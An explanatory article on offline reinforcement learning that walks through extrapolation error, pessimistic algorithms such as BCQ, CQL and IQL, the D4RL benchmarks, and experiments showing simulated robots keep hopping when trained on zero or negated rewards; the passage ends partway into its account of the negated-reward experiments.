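# Why offline reinforcement learning can keep a behaviour that its reward penalises

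## Learning a policy from recorded experience

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) is machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recorded experience, without new trials of its own. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated one-legged robot this way, using recordings of it hopping forward. The trained robot still hopped forward, even though the reward used in training penalised it for doing so.

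In theory, reinforcement learning should not keep a behaviour that its reward penalises, because it searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Its users usually complain about the opposite problem, where a slightly wrong reward produces badly wrong behaviour.

### States, rewards and returns

At each step of a reinforcement-learning problem, the robot is in some state *s* (for the hopper, the positions and speeds of its body and joints), takes an action *a* (the torques at its joints), receives a numerical reward *r*, and arrives in a new state *s′*. A policy π(*a*|*s*) gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and its record is a trajectory.

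What the learner tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 100, while the same reward for 20 steps totals about 18. Ending early therefore lowers the total when rewards are positive and raises it when they are negative, which matters for a robot that can end an episode by falling over.

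A value function gives the return to expect. V(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* under a given policy, and Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected return after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. The two ends of a step fit together in the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s′* is the next state and *a′* is the action the policy picks there. Most algorithms in this field learn Q by making this equation hold a little better at each update. They estimate the value of one step from their own estimate of the next, which causes problems when learning from recorded data.

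### What changes when there are no new trials

In online reinforcement learning, the program can try an action and observe the result. If it overestimates the value of making a robot lean far forward, the robot leans, falls and earns a low return, and the program lowers its estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines offline RL as learning from previously collected data without any further online collection, which removes this check. Offline RL is appealing in fields like healthcare and robotics, where a trial can injure someone or break something and many records may already exist.

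The learner gets only a list of transitions (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*). The reward is one column of that list, so an experimenter can overwrite it without changing the recorded motion. Li and colleagues made their negated reward this way, by multiplying the true reward by minus one.

The behaviour policy is the controller, or mixture of controllers, that produced the recordings. The data support is the set of state-action pairs that have non-zero probability under the data distribution. The support can include a state but exclude most of the actions possible in it. For example, the hopper may have passed through a certain crouch many times and pushed off in much the same way each time. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in the data and those that the learned policy would meet. Any improvement requires some shift, because a policy that never departs from the behaviour policy's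 usual actions cannot do much better than it.

The simplest way to avoid the shift is behaviour cloning (BC), which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the action the behaviour policy took in a given state. BC does not use the reward, so negating the reward leaves the learned policy unchanged. This makes BC a reference point for what an algorithm would do if it ignored the reward.

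### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on fixed data

Q-learning looks like the natural tool for recordings, because it can learn from transitions that some other policy produced. For each recorded transition it moves Q(*s*, *a*) towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The reward and the next state come from the recording, but the maximum is taken over every action possible in *s′*, and with continuous torques almost none of those actions occur in the data. The network that represents Q has nothing to fit for the missing actions, so its output for them is a guess.

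For example, suppose that in *s′* the recordings contain one action, worth 10, and that no other action is worth more. The network correctly estimates 10 for the recorded action, but it estimates 7, 9, 12 and 14 for four unrecorded actions. The maximum is 14, so the target for the previous step becomes *r* + 13.86 instead of the correct *r* + 9.90. Estimates that are too low do no harm here because the target uses only the maximum, but any estimate above 10 makes the target too high.

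This error spreads to earlier states, because the state *s* is itself the next state of some earlier transition, and its inflated value goes into that transition's target. If the maximum overshoots by ε at every state, the accumulated bias *b* settles where *b* = γ(*b* + ε), which gives *b* = γε/(1 − γ), or 99ε at γ = 0.99. An overshoot of 4 per step then becomes an overestimate of 396 for behaviour whose true value is 10. This calculation assumes that ε is constant. With a neural network, raising the value of a recorded action tends to raise the values of similar unrecorded actions too, so the next maximum can be even higher.

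Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error and traced it to algorithms that select actions by estimated value without accounting for the estimate's accuracy. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also describe how errors on unseen actions accumulate and drive the policy towards actions whose values are overestimated. An online learner makes these errors too, but it then tries the overrated action and records a result worse than estimated, which an offline learner cannot do.

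Continuous torques make the problem worse but do not cause it. In Atari games, which have only a handful of joystick actions, existing algorithms trained on fixed data from a single behaviour policy still did worse than that policy (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). The algorithms that performed best were also the ones with stable value estimates. To address the problem, researchers from 2018 on developed algorithms that keep the policy close to its data.

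### The D4RL recordings

Most of the experiments on ignored rewards use D4RL, a collection of datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) published as a benchmark for offline RL. Each task pairs a training dataset with a simulator, in which the experimenter runs the finished policy to measure its performance. The locomotion tasks involve three simulated robots that move in a vertical plane. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and HalfCheetah runs on a front and a back leg.

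Each robot has five datasets. Fu and colleagues describe four of them, and DI-engine's *D4RL (MuJoCo)*, a documentation page for a reinforcement-learning library, also describes the fifth, the expert set. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which appears throughout, is a standard online algorithm. Dataset sizes are from the original release.

| Dataset | How it came about | Steps, Hopper | Steps, HalfCheetah |
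|---|---|---|---|
| random | A randomly initialised policy acts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| medium | SAC trains online and stops early; the half-trained policy acts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay | Everything SAC recorded during training, up to the medium level | 200,920 | 101,000 |
| medium-expert | Equal parts of medium and expert data | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| expert | A fully trained SAC policy acts | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

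The sets differ in breadth as much as in quality. The medium set records the behaviour of one policy, while the medium-replay set comes from a succession of policies, including poor early ones, and so contains many more ways of moving. Fu and colleagues added the mixtures partly to test methods that stay close to the behaviour policy, which they expected might fail on data that includes poor trajectories.

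### What the robots earn

Write *v* for forward speed, ‖*a*‖² for the sum of the squared torques and *c* for a small constant, which differs between the two robots. The true rewards per step are:

$$r_{\text{Hopper}} = 1 + v - c\,\lVert a\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad r_{\text{HalfCheetah}} = v - c\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

The 1 in Hopper's reward is a bonus for staying alive. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, or after 1,000 steps if it doesn't. When a fall ends the episode, the last recorded step is a terminal transition, and an algorithm counts no reward after it. HalfCheetah episodes have no terminal transitions and always run 1,000 steps. A robot that reaches the time limit could have kept going, so the limit is not a terminal state. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer library of datasets, warns that an algorithm that treats a time limit as a terminal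 state gets biased value estimates.

By these formulas, a policy that followed the negated reward would run backward in HalfCheetah, since standing still earns nothing and no behaviour can end the episode early. In Hopper, where each step alive now carries a penalty of 1, the policy would have two good options. It could fall at once, which ends the episode, or hop backward at a speed greater than 1, so that the reward for moving exceeds the penalty for staying alive. Hopping forward for 1,000 steps, as an expert does, is close to the worst thing it could do.

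### The normalised score

Raw returns differ widely from robot to robot, so Fu and colleagues put them on a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

The return here is the plain undiscounted sum over an episode. The random return comes from an agent that draws its actions uniformly, the expert return from a SAC agent. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (2021) lists the reference values: −20.27 and 3234.3 for Hopper, −280.18 and 12135.0 for HalfCheetah. For Hopper the formula becomes:

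$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} + 20.27}{3254.57}$$

The score always uses the true reward, even when the policy was trained on a different one. A high score after training on a negated reward therefore means that the policy did what its training reward penalised.

A hopper that falls immediately has a return near 0 and a Hopper score of about 0.6. One that balanced on the spot for all 1,000 steps would collect about 1,000 in alive bonuses and score 31. A score in the twenties or thirties is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of forward hopping. A score of 80 is strong evidence, because an episode can yield at most 1,000 from staying alive and the rest of the return must come from forward speed.

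Fu and colleagues ran SAC, an online algorithm, without modification on the fixed datasets alone, and it did badly. SAC replaces the explicit maximum with a policy network, but it trains that network to choose actions with high Q, so it is subject to the same errors. On Hopper's medium data, SAC's return was 5.7, a score of 0.8 on this scale, while behaviour cloning's was 923.5, a score of 29.0. On the medium-expert data, half of which shows expert hopping, SAC scored 1.6 and cloning 111.9. On HalfCheetah's medium data, SAC scored −4.3, worse than random actions.

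HalfCheetah's random data was an exception, with offline SAC scoring 30.5 and cloning only 2.1. The data contained no behaviour worth cloning, and its random actions covered a wide range of torques, which probably left SAC with fewer values to guess. So ordinary off-policy learning can use the reward in recorded data when the coverage is broad, but on narrow data it does worse than cloning, which doesn't use the reward.

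D4RL is now six years old, and Younis and colleagues call it "still the default offline RL benchmark". However, its datasets depend on versions of the simulator interface that nobody maintains, and they do not include the settings used to generate them. Minari, a library by Younis and colleagues, regenerates D4RL's navigation and manipulation tasks on current software and replaces the locomotion recordings with new ones from stronger agents. The new HalfCheetah expert earns 1.34 times the return of D4RL's, so a score of 100 represents a higher return in Minari than in D4RL, and the two sets of scores are not comparable.

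The new Hopper data are also a weak test of whether the reward affects what an algorithm learns, because on the lowest of the three skill levels, copying the recorded actions works about as well as using the reward. Behaviour cloning, which only copies, scores 83.4 there, and the five other methods that Younis and colleagues tested, all of which use the reward in some way, score between 82.6 and 83.9. These are best-checkpoint averages over three seeds, which the paper presents only as sanity checks.

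## 2018 to 2022: algorithms that keep the policy close to its data

An offline learner cannot test an action it has overrated, so the algorithms of 2018 to 2022 use pessimism to steer the policy away from such actions. Pessimism here means any method that makes an offline algorithm assign low value to actions or futures that the data does not cover. One common form, behaviour regularisation, penalises the policy for departing from the behaviour policy.

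These methods discourage the policy from departing from its data, whatever makes a departure attractive. This prevents bad mistakes when the learner has badly overestimated the value of an unrecorded action, but it also protects the recorded behaviour when an experimenter penalises it.

### Choosing among actions the data would produce

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* reports a test on Hopper with two copies of DDPG, an online algorithm for continuous actions. Both copies trained at the same time on the same growing record of experience, but only one of them produced that experience by acting. The other copy did much worse in every trial.

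The paper's remedy is batch-constrained Q-learning. In a problem small enough to list every state and action in a table, it changes one thing in the Q-learning target, which is that the maximum covers only recorded actions:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \,:\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')$$

Here 𝒟 is the dataset. In the earlier example, the one recorded action was worth 10 and the guesses for the others ran up to 14. The maximum is now 10, so the target is correct. If the environment is deterministic and the data consists of whole trajectories, this rule finds the best policy, as measured by the reward in the data, that uses only recorded transitions. If that reward were negated, the tabular rule would follow the negated reward as far as the recordings allow.

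Exact torques almost never repeat, so the version for robots, BCQ, replaces the list of recorded actions with a generative model *G*, a network that learns to produce actions resembling those in the data. BCQ draws *n* candidates from *G*, a second network ξ shifts each by at most Φ, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest Q:

$$\pi(s) = \underset{a_i + \xi(s,a_i,\Phi)}{\arg\max}\; Q\big(s,\, a_i + \xi(s,a_i,\Phi)\big), \qquad a_i \sim G(s),\; i = 1,\dots,n$$

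The settings *n* and Φ control how closely the policy follows the data. BCQ is close to behaviour cloning when *n* = 1 and Φ = 0, and becomes ordinary Q-learning with very many candidates and a Φ that spans the whole range of torques. To deal with unfamiliar future states, BCQ trains two Q-networks and gives an adjustable weight, λ, to the lower of their estimates, which reduces the value of states where the networks disagree.

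BCQ can do more than copy the behaviour in its data. In one test, an expert collected the data while choosing 30% of its actions at random and adding noise to the rest, and BCQ clearly outperformed this noisy expert.

### Charging for divergence

A softer approach leaves every action available and attaches a price to unusual ones. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a general framework of this kind, BRAC. Write μ for the behaviour policy. The price is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as π puts probability on actions that are rare under μ:

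$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}$$

The policy then maximises expected value minus α times this divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\mu(\cdot|s)\big)$$

BRAC has two variants. Policy regularisation subtracts the penalty for departing from the data only when it updates the policy. Value penalty also subtracts it in the target for Q, so an action loses value if it leads to states where the policy will have to depart from the data. Value penalty did slightly better in most of Wu and colleagues' experiments, and none of the four divergence measures they compared was consistently best.

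The choice of α mattered more. For KL, five values from 0.1 to 10 were tried, and the best were chosen by running the trained policies in the simulator, which is impossible for someone who has only recorded data. The learned Q-values predicted poorly which policy would perform well.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the idea to one added term. They took TD3, an online algorithm whose policy outputs a single action per state, and subtracted the squared distance between that action and the recorded one:

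$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{mean of } |Q(s,a)|}$$

In TD3+BC, a larger α weakens the constraint, whereas in BRAC it strengthens it. The default is α = 2.5. TD3+BC's normalised scores on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets summed to 979.3, compared with 595.3 for behaviour cloning. Without the cloning term, the algorithm performed poorly except on some of the random datasets. Scores also fell on some tasks at α = 1, where imitation dominates, and at α = 4, where the Q term dominates.

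Dividing by the mean size of Q keeps the two terms in proportion across tasks with different rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten also leaves the balance unchanged, because Q grows tenfold and λ shrinks tenfold. Scaling up a negated reward to make the penalty harsher therefore doesn't increase its influence on the policy.

### Lowering the value of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) puts the pessimism into the value function. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual squared error between Q and its target *y*:

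$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down the values of whichever actions have the highest values. The term after it pushes up the values of recorded actions. In the earlier example, 86% of the downward push falls on the unrecorded action whose value was guessed at 14, and 12% falls on the one guessed at 12. Almost none falls on the recorded action, which also receives nearly all the upward push.

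A simpler version of the objective, in which the downward push follows the current policy π, has an exact solution. Setting the derivative to zero for each action gives:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

CQL lowers an action's estimated value in proportion to how much more often the policy takes it than it appears in the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with α large enough, the average of these lowered values under the policy does not exceed the policy's true value, which rules out the runaway overestimates of ordinary Q-learning. They also prove that maximising the lowered values is the same as maximising the return in the recorded data minus α times a divergence from the behaviour policy. CQL therefore penalises departures from the behaviour policy much as BRAC does, although it has no explicit constraint on the policy. For continuous control,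 CQL adjusts α automatically during training.

Published scores with the true reward are high. On a mixture of random and expert Hopper data, CQL scored 110.5 and behaviour cloning scored 10.1. This comparison cannot establish that the reward allowed CQL to separate expert hopping from random flailing, because every run used the true reward and the pessimism was present throughout.

### Learning only from recorded actions

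CQL still has to evaluate unrecorded actions in order to lower them. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never evaluates them at all. It fits a separate state value V to the Q-values of recorded actions, using a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(\delta<0)\big|\,\delta^2\Big], \qquad \delta = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

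The indicator **1**(δ < 0) equals 1 when the recorded action is worth less than V and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, actions worth more than V and actions worth less get equal weight, so V is the average value of the recorded actions. As τ approaches 1, low-valued actions lose their influence and V approaches the value of the best recorded action. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which builds on IQL, gives 0.7 as the typical setting.

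The target for Q is then *r* + γV(*s′*), which involves no guess about an unseen action. To obtain a policy, IQL runs behaviour cloning with a weight on each recorded action:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\ln\pi(a|s)\Big]$$

At β = 0, every action has weight 1 and the result is plain behaviour cloning. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes β as moving the policy between the behaviour policy and the greedy policy, which takes the highest-valued action.

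### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Online algorithms often add a bonus to rarely tried actions so that the learner explores them. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) flips the sign of that bonus. The resulting algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), works backwards from the end of an episode and subtracts a penalty wherever records are few:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s')\big] - \frac{b}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

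Here *n*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the pair occurs in the data. The penalty guards against sampling error. An action tried four times may have a high average return by luck, but if one tried ten thousand times has a high average, luck is probably not the reason. The strength of the penalty is set by *b*, which grows in proportion to *H*, the number of steps in an episode, in the tabular analysis of *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021).

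Counting is impossible when states are continuous. MOPO, a model-based method from 2020, trains networks to predict the next state and reward, then trains the policy in this learned simulator. It replaces the predicted reward *r̂* with *r̂*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*), where *u* estimates the networks' uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could exploit the simulator's errors to collect reward that doesn't exist in the real environment. Li and colleagues place MOPO in the same family as PEVI.

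### Optimising against the worst consistent value function

Many value functions fit a limited set of recordings equally well and differ only where data is missing. PSPI (2021) and ATAC (2022) evaluate each policy with an unfavourable member of that set. In ATAC, a critic *f* solves:

$$f_\pi = \arg\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(f(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi))^2\big]$$

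Here *f*(*s*, π) is the value the critic *f* gives the policy's action in state *s*. The left-hand term pushes this value as low as possible relative to the value of the recorded actions, and the squared error keeps *f* consistent with the recorded rewards and transitions. The policy then maximises the left-hand term given that critic. PSPI uses the policy's value at the start of an episode instead of the comparison with recorded actions.

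Both methods are meant to prevent a policy from scoring well just because the critic overestimates its value where there is no data to check the estimate. In ATAC, a small β lets the critic fit the data less closely and makes the algorithm more pessimistic. At β = 0, ATAC doesn't use the rewards at all and only imitates the behaviour in the data.

### How a constraint outweighs a penalty

The effect of such a constraint on a penalised behaviour is easiest to calculate for a single decision with a KL charge. There is one state, each action *a* earns a known reward *r*(*a*), and the policy maximises:

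$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}$$

The probabilities must sum to 1, which a Lagrange multiplier η enforces. Setting the derivative with respect to π(*a*) to zero gives

$$r(a) - \alpha\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} - \alpha - \eta = 0$$

and solving for π(*a*) gives

$$\pi(a) = \mu(a)\,e^{r(a)/\alpha}\,e^{-1-\eta/\alpha} \;\propto\; \mu(a)\,e^{r(a)/\alpha}$$

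The objective is concave, so this policy maximises it. The last factor is the same for every action, so it only scales the probabilities to sum to 1. The learned policy is therefore the behaviour policy with each action's probability multiplied by a factor that depends on that action's reward.

Now suppose that the data hops forward 99% of the time and stands still 1% of the time, and that the training reward charges 1 for hopping and 0 for standing. With α = 1:

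$$\pi(\text{hop}) = \frac{0.99\,e^{-1}}{0.99\,e^{-1} + 0.01\,e^{0}} = \frac{0.364}{0.374} = 97.3\%$$

The penalty reduces the policy's hopping only from 99% to 97.3%. Compared with copying the data, always standing would remove an average penalty of 0.99 but add a divergence term of ln 100, about 4.6. The policy therefore keeps hopping, even though every number in the calculation is correct.

With α = 0.1 the same change of behaviour costs 0.46, less than it saves, and the policy hops about 0.4% of the time. For a penalty *p* on hopping, the odds of hopping against standing are 99*e*^(−*p*/α), so the two actions break even at *p* = α ln 99, or about 4.6α. The five KL weights that Wu and colleagues searched cover the whole range from compliance to near-indifference:

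| α | Hopping at a penalty of 1 | Penalty at which hopping falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 77.9% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 97.3% | 4.6 |
| 3 | 98.6% | 13.8 |
| 10 | 98.9% | 46 |

In a task with many steps, Q replaces *r*, and the difference in Q between the two actions has to exceed 4.6α. That difference can be smaller or larger than the total penalty for hopping might suggest. Standing for one step and then hopping again avoids only one step's penalty, while a fall that ends the episode avoids all the later ones. Pessimism about later states adds a separate long-horizon effect, which Li and colleagues analysed in 2023.

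### The same decision under the other algorithms

IQL behaves the same way, with β in the role of 1/α. *AlignIQL* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) derives the form π ∝ μ exp(βQ) for the policy that IQL extracts. The value step adds a second obstacle. At τ = 0.7, the state value V in the example is −0.977, only slightly above the average of −0.99 and far from the 0 that standing would earn. The values of earlier states therefore barely reflect the better option available here. V reaches −0.5 only at τ = 0.99.

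CQL holds the policy closer to the data than a KL term with the same α. In the version of CQL that can be solved exactly, the policy stands with probability 0.01 + 0.0099*p*/(2α), as long as that value is below 1. At a penalty of 1, the policy stands 1.5% of the time when α = 1 and 6.0% when α = 0.1, whereas the KL term with α = 0.1 produced almost pure standing. The break-even penalty is about 99α. It is higher under CQL because CQL's divergence grows with an action's rarity in the data, while the KL term grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. The practical version of CQL differs in detail and tunes α during training, so no single setting gives the size of the barrier.

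In this one-decision case, if *f* can take any value, solving the critic's problem in PSPI and ATAC gives the same policy as this version of CQL with α = 1/(2β). Their break-even penalty is therefore about 50/β.

In TD3+BC, whether the policy hops or stands depends on the length of the task. If hopping is a torque of 1, standing is a torque of 0, and we compare only these two choices, switching from hopping to standing raises the average squared distance from the data by 0.98. In a single decision, the normalised gain in Q from switching is 2.5/0.99, or about 2.5, which exceeds 0.98, so the policy stands. In a long task at γ = 0.99 that penalises hopping at every step, the typical size of Q is about 100 times one step's penalty. The normalised gain from skipping one hop is then only about 2.5/100 = 0.025, so the policy hops. Because of the normalisation, both results hold for a penalty of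 any size.

PEVI's uncertainty penalties depend on the amount of data as well as the proportion of each action in it. With 9,900 recorded hops and 100 recorded stands, the penalties differ by about 0.09*b* in favour of hopping. At *b* = 1, a reward penalty of 1 on hopping easily outweighs that difference. But *b* grows with the length of the episode, and at *b* = 1,000 the difference is 90. A hundred times as much data in the same proportions would reduce it to 9 but leave the KL penalty unchanged.

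BCQ does not mark an action down for being rare, so it chooses standing whenever standing is among the candidates, however small the penalty on hopping. But if the generative model reproduces the data's proportions, ten samples include standing only 9.6% of the time, and the policy hops the other 90.4%. Reducing hopping to half the time takes 69 samples.

### When the alternative is missing from the data

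If standing never occurs in the data, μ(stand) = 0 and the KL solution gives standing probability zero whatever its reward. Hopping is then the only action left, so its penalty cancels out of the formula and the policy hops 100% of the time, whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000,000.

A *missing alternative* produces the same behaviour as an *outweighed penalty*, where the data contain the alternative but the penalty is too small to overcome the constraint. A larger penalty or a smaller α can reverse an outweighed penalty, although TD3+BC cancels any change in the reward's overall scale. Neither change helps when the alternative is missing. The remedy then is to add data that contain it or to let the policy take unrecorded actions, which brings back the guesses that pessimism was meant to prevent.

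For the hopper with a negated reward, the good options were falling at once and hopping backward. An expert's recordings probably contain almost no backward hopping, so that option is nearly missing from the data, but a half-trained policy's recordings likely include many falls. So with the same robot, one alternative can be missing from the data, while another is present but the penalty that favours it is outweighed.

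With neural networks, the boundary is less sharp than the formula suggests. BRAC can estimate the behaviour policy with a bell-shaped distribution, which gives every action a nonzero probability. Shifting the policy's average action by five standard deviations then adds a penalty of 12.5α, which is large but finite. TD3+BC's squared distance is also finite everywhere. In both methods, a big enough advantage in Q can therefore pull the policy outside the data, where Q is a guess. The table shows how each algorithm treats the two cases.

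| Algorithm | What tightens the constraint | Alternative recorded but rare | Alternative missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Smaller *n* or Φ | Wins whenever the model proposes it, at any penalty | Out of reach beyond a shift of Φ |
| BRAC with KL | Larger α | Wins if the penalty exceeds α times the log of the odds against it | Infinite charge in theory, large in practice |
| TD3+BC | Smaller α | Scaling the whole reward makes no difference | Finite charge, but Q is a guess |
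| CQL | Larger α | Needs a penalty roughly in proportion to its rarity | Value falls, with no recorded target to stop it |
| IQL | Smaller β or τ | As for KL, with α = 1/β | Appears in no part of the training |
| PEVI | Larger *b* | Wins if the penalty exceeds the gap in uncertainty | Keeps the lowest possible value |
| MOPO | Larger λ | Wins if the penalty exceeds the gap in model uncertainty | Available if the learned simulator is confident about it |
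| PSPI, ATAC | Smaller β | As for CQL, with α = 1/(2β) | The worst consistent critic can rate it very low |

An experimenter can try to tell the cases apart by gradually loosening the constraint. If the constraint was outweighing the penalty, the penalty should start to change the policy's behaviour at some point, whereas an action missing from the data stays missing at every setting. The test becomes unreliable when the constraint is very loose, because extrapolation error returns. If a robot stops hopping at such a setting, the cause may be the penalty or a wrong value estimate for an action that isn't in the data.

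## 2021 to 2023: training with the reward removed or reversed

To test directly how much a policy's good score depends on the reward, one can overwrite the rewards in the dataset, train again and score the new policy with the true reward. Two groups did this independently. Both tried a constant reward, and one also tried the reversed reward.

### Constant rewards

In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) studied how to train policies from human preferences. A person compares two short recorded clips, a network fits a reward to many such choices, and an offline algorithm trains a policy on the fitted reward. To tell a good fitted reward from a bad one, they needed tasks in which a bad reward produces a bad policy. They therefore tried D4RL tasks with rewards that carried no information about the task, and in many of them the policy did about as well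 as with the true reward, or better.

The journal version, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gives the full results. In one condition every recorded reward became zero, and in the other it became the average reward of the dataset. The four algorithms were BCQ, CQL, BEAR (which, like BCQ, keeps the policy's actions close to the recorded ones) and advantage-weighted regression (AWR). AWR is behaviour cloning with a weight on each recorded action, much like the policy step of IQL. These are AWR's plain returns, averaged over three random seeds:

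| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 1045.6 | 1127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
| Maze2D, small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
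| Maze2D, medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

Removing the reward lowers AWR's return by about 5% on HalfCheetah's medium data. On the three Hopper datasets in the table, training with the average reward gives slightly higher returns than training with the true reward.

For the zero reward, Shin and colleagues show exactly why this happens. AWR trains its policy by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ln\pi(a|s)\; e^{(R(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}\Big]$$

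where *R*(*s*, *a*) is the return that followed the recorded action and *V*(*s*) is the estimated average for that state. If every reward is zero, *R* and *V* are both zero, every weight is *e*⁰ = 1, and what remains is the objective of behaviour cloning. AWR's zero-reward column is therefore a behaviour-cloning column.

A constant nonzero reward can still carry information when some episodes end early, as Shin and colleagues point out. If the constant is 1 and γ = 0.99, a recorded action with 20 steps left before a fall has a return of about 18, while one with 500 steps left has a return of about 99. AWR then gives more weight to the second action, even though every reward is the same. Their results fit this explanation. On all five Hopper datasets, where falls end episodes and the average reward is positive, training with the average reward does better than training with zero reward. On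 HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length, the average reward does better on three datasets and worse on two. With three seeds per figure, no single difference is strong evidence, but the pattern across the Hopper datasets is consistent.

Shin and colleagues conjecture that expert data makes the reward unnecessary because many offline algorithms resemble behaviour cloning, and cloning an expert gives expert performance. Their AWR results are poor evidence for this because AWR falls far short of expert performance on HalfCheetah's expert data even with the true reward, where its return is 467.8, a normalised score of 6. Their BEAR results are better evidence. On the same data, BEAR's return is 11,329 with the true reward and 10,628 with the zero reward, or normalised scores of about 94 and 88.

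CQL's results depend on how varied the data is. On HalfCheetah's medium data, which one policy produced, CQL's return falls only from 5,547 to 5,037 when the training reward is set to zero. On the medium-replay data, which many policies produced, it falls from 5,603 to −512.

Maze2D is the clearest exception. The task is to push a ball through a maze to a fixed target, but the recording is one long trajectory in which the ball travels between randomly chosen points. The ball's motion doesn't show where the target is, so only the reward can identify it. With the zero reward, AWR's return in the small maze drops from 104.4 to 55.0, close to the 49.5 of a random policy. In the medium maze, AWR does worse than the random policy.

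In another experiment, Shin and colleagues came close to reversing a reward. They recorded 1,000 random trajectories of CartPole, a cart with a hinged pole, each lasting 200 steps whatever the pole did. They then fitted one reward to a preference for clockwise spinning and another to a preference for counter-clockwise spinning. In the random data, the pole spun each way for about 72 of the 200 steps. The policy trained for clockwise spinning spun the pole that way for 128 steps, and the policy trained for counter-clockwise spinning did so for 190. Offline training can follow a reversed preference, at least when the recordings contain both directions equally.

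### Random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues learned of this work only after submitting their own. They trained ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the decision transformer with three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, and the negated reward. The decision transformer is a network that predicts the next action from the recent history and a target return, and it does not use pessimism. Its target was the return of a trajectory drawn from the best tenth of the data, as measured by the reward in use.

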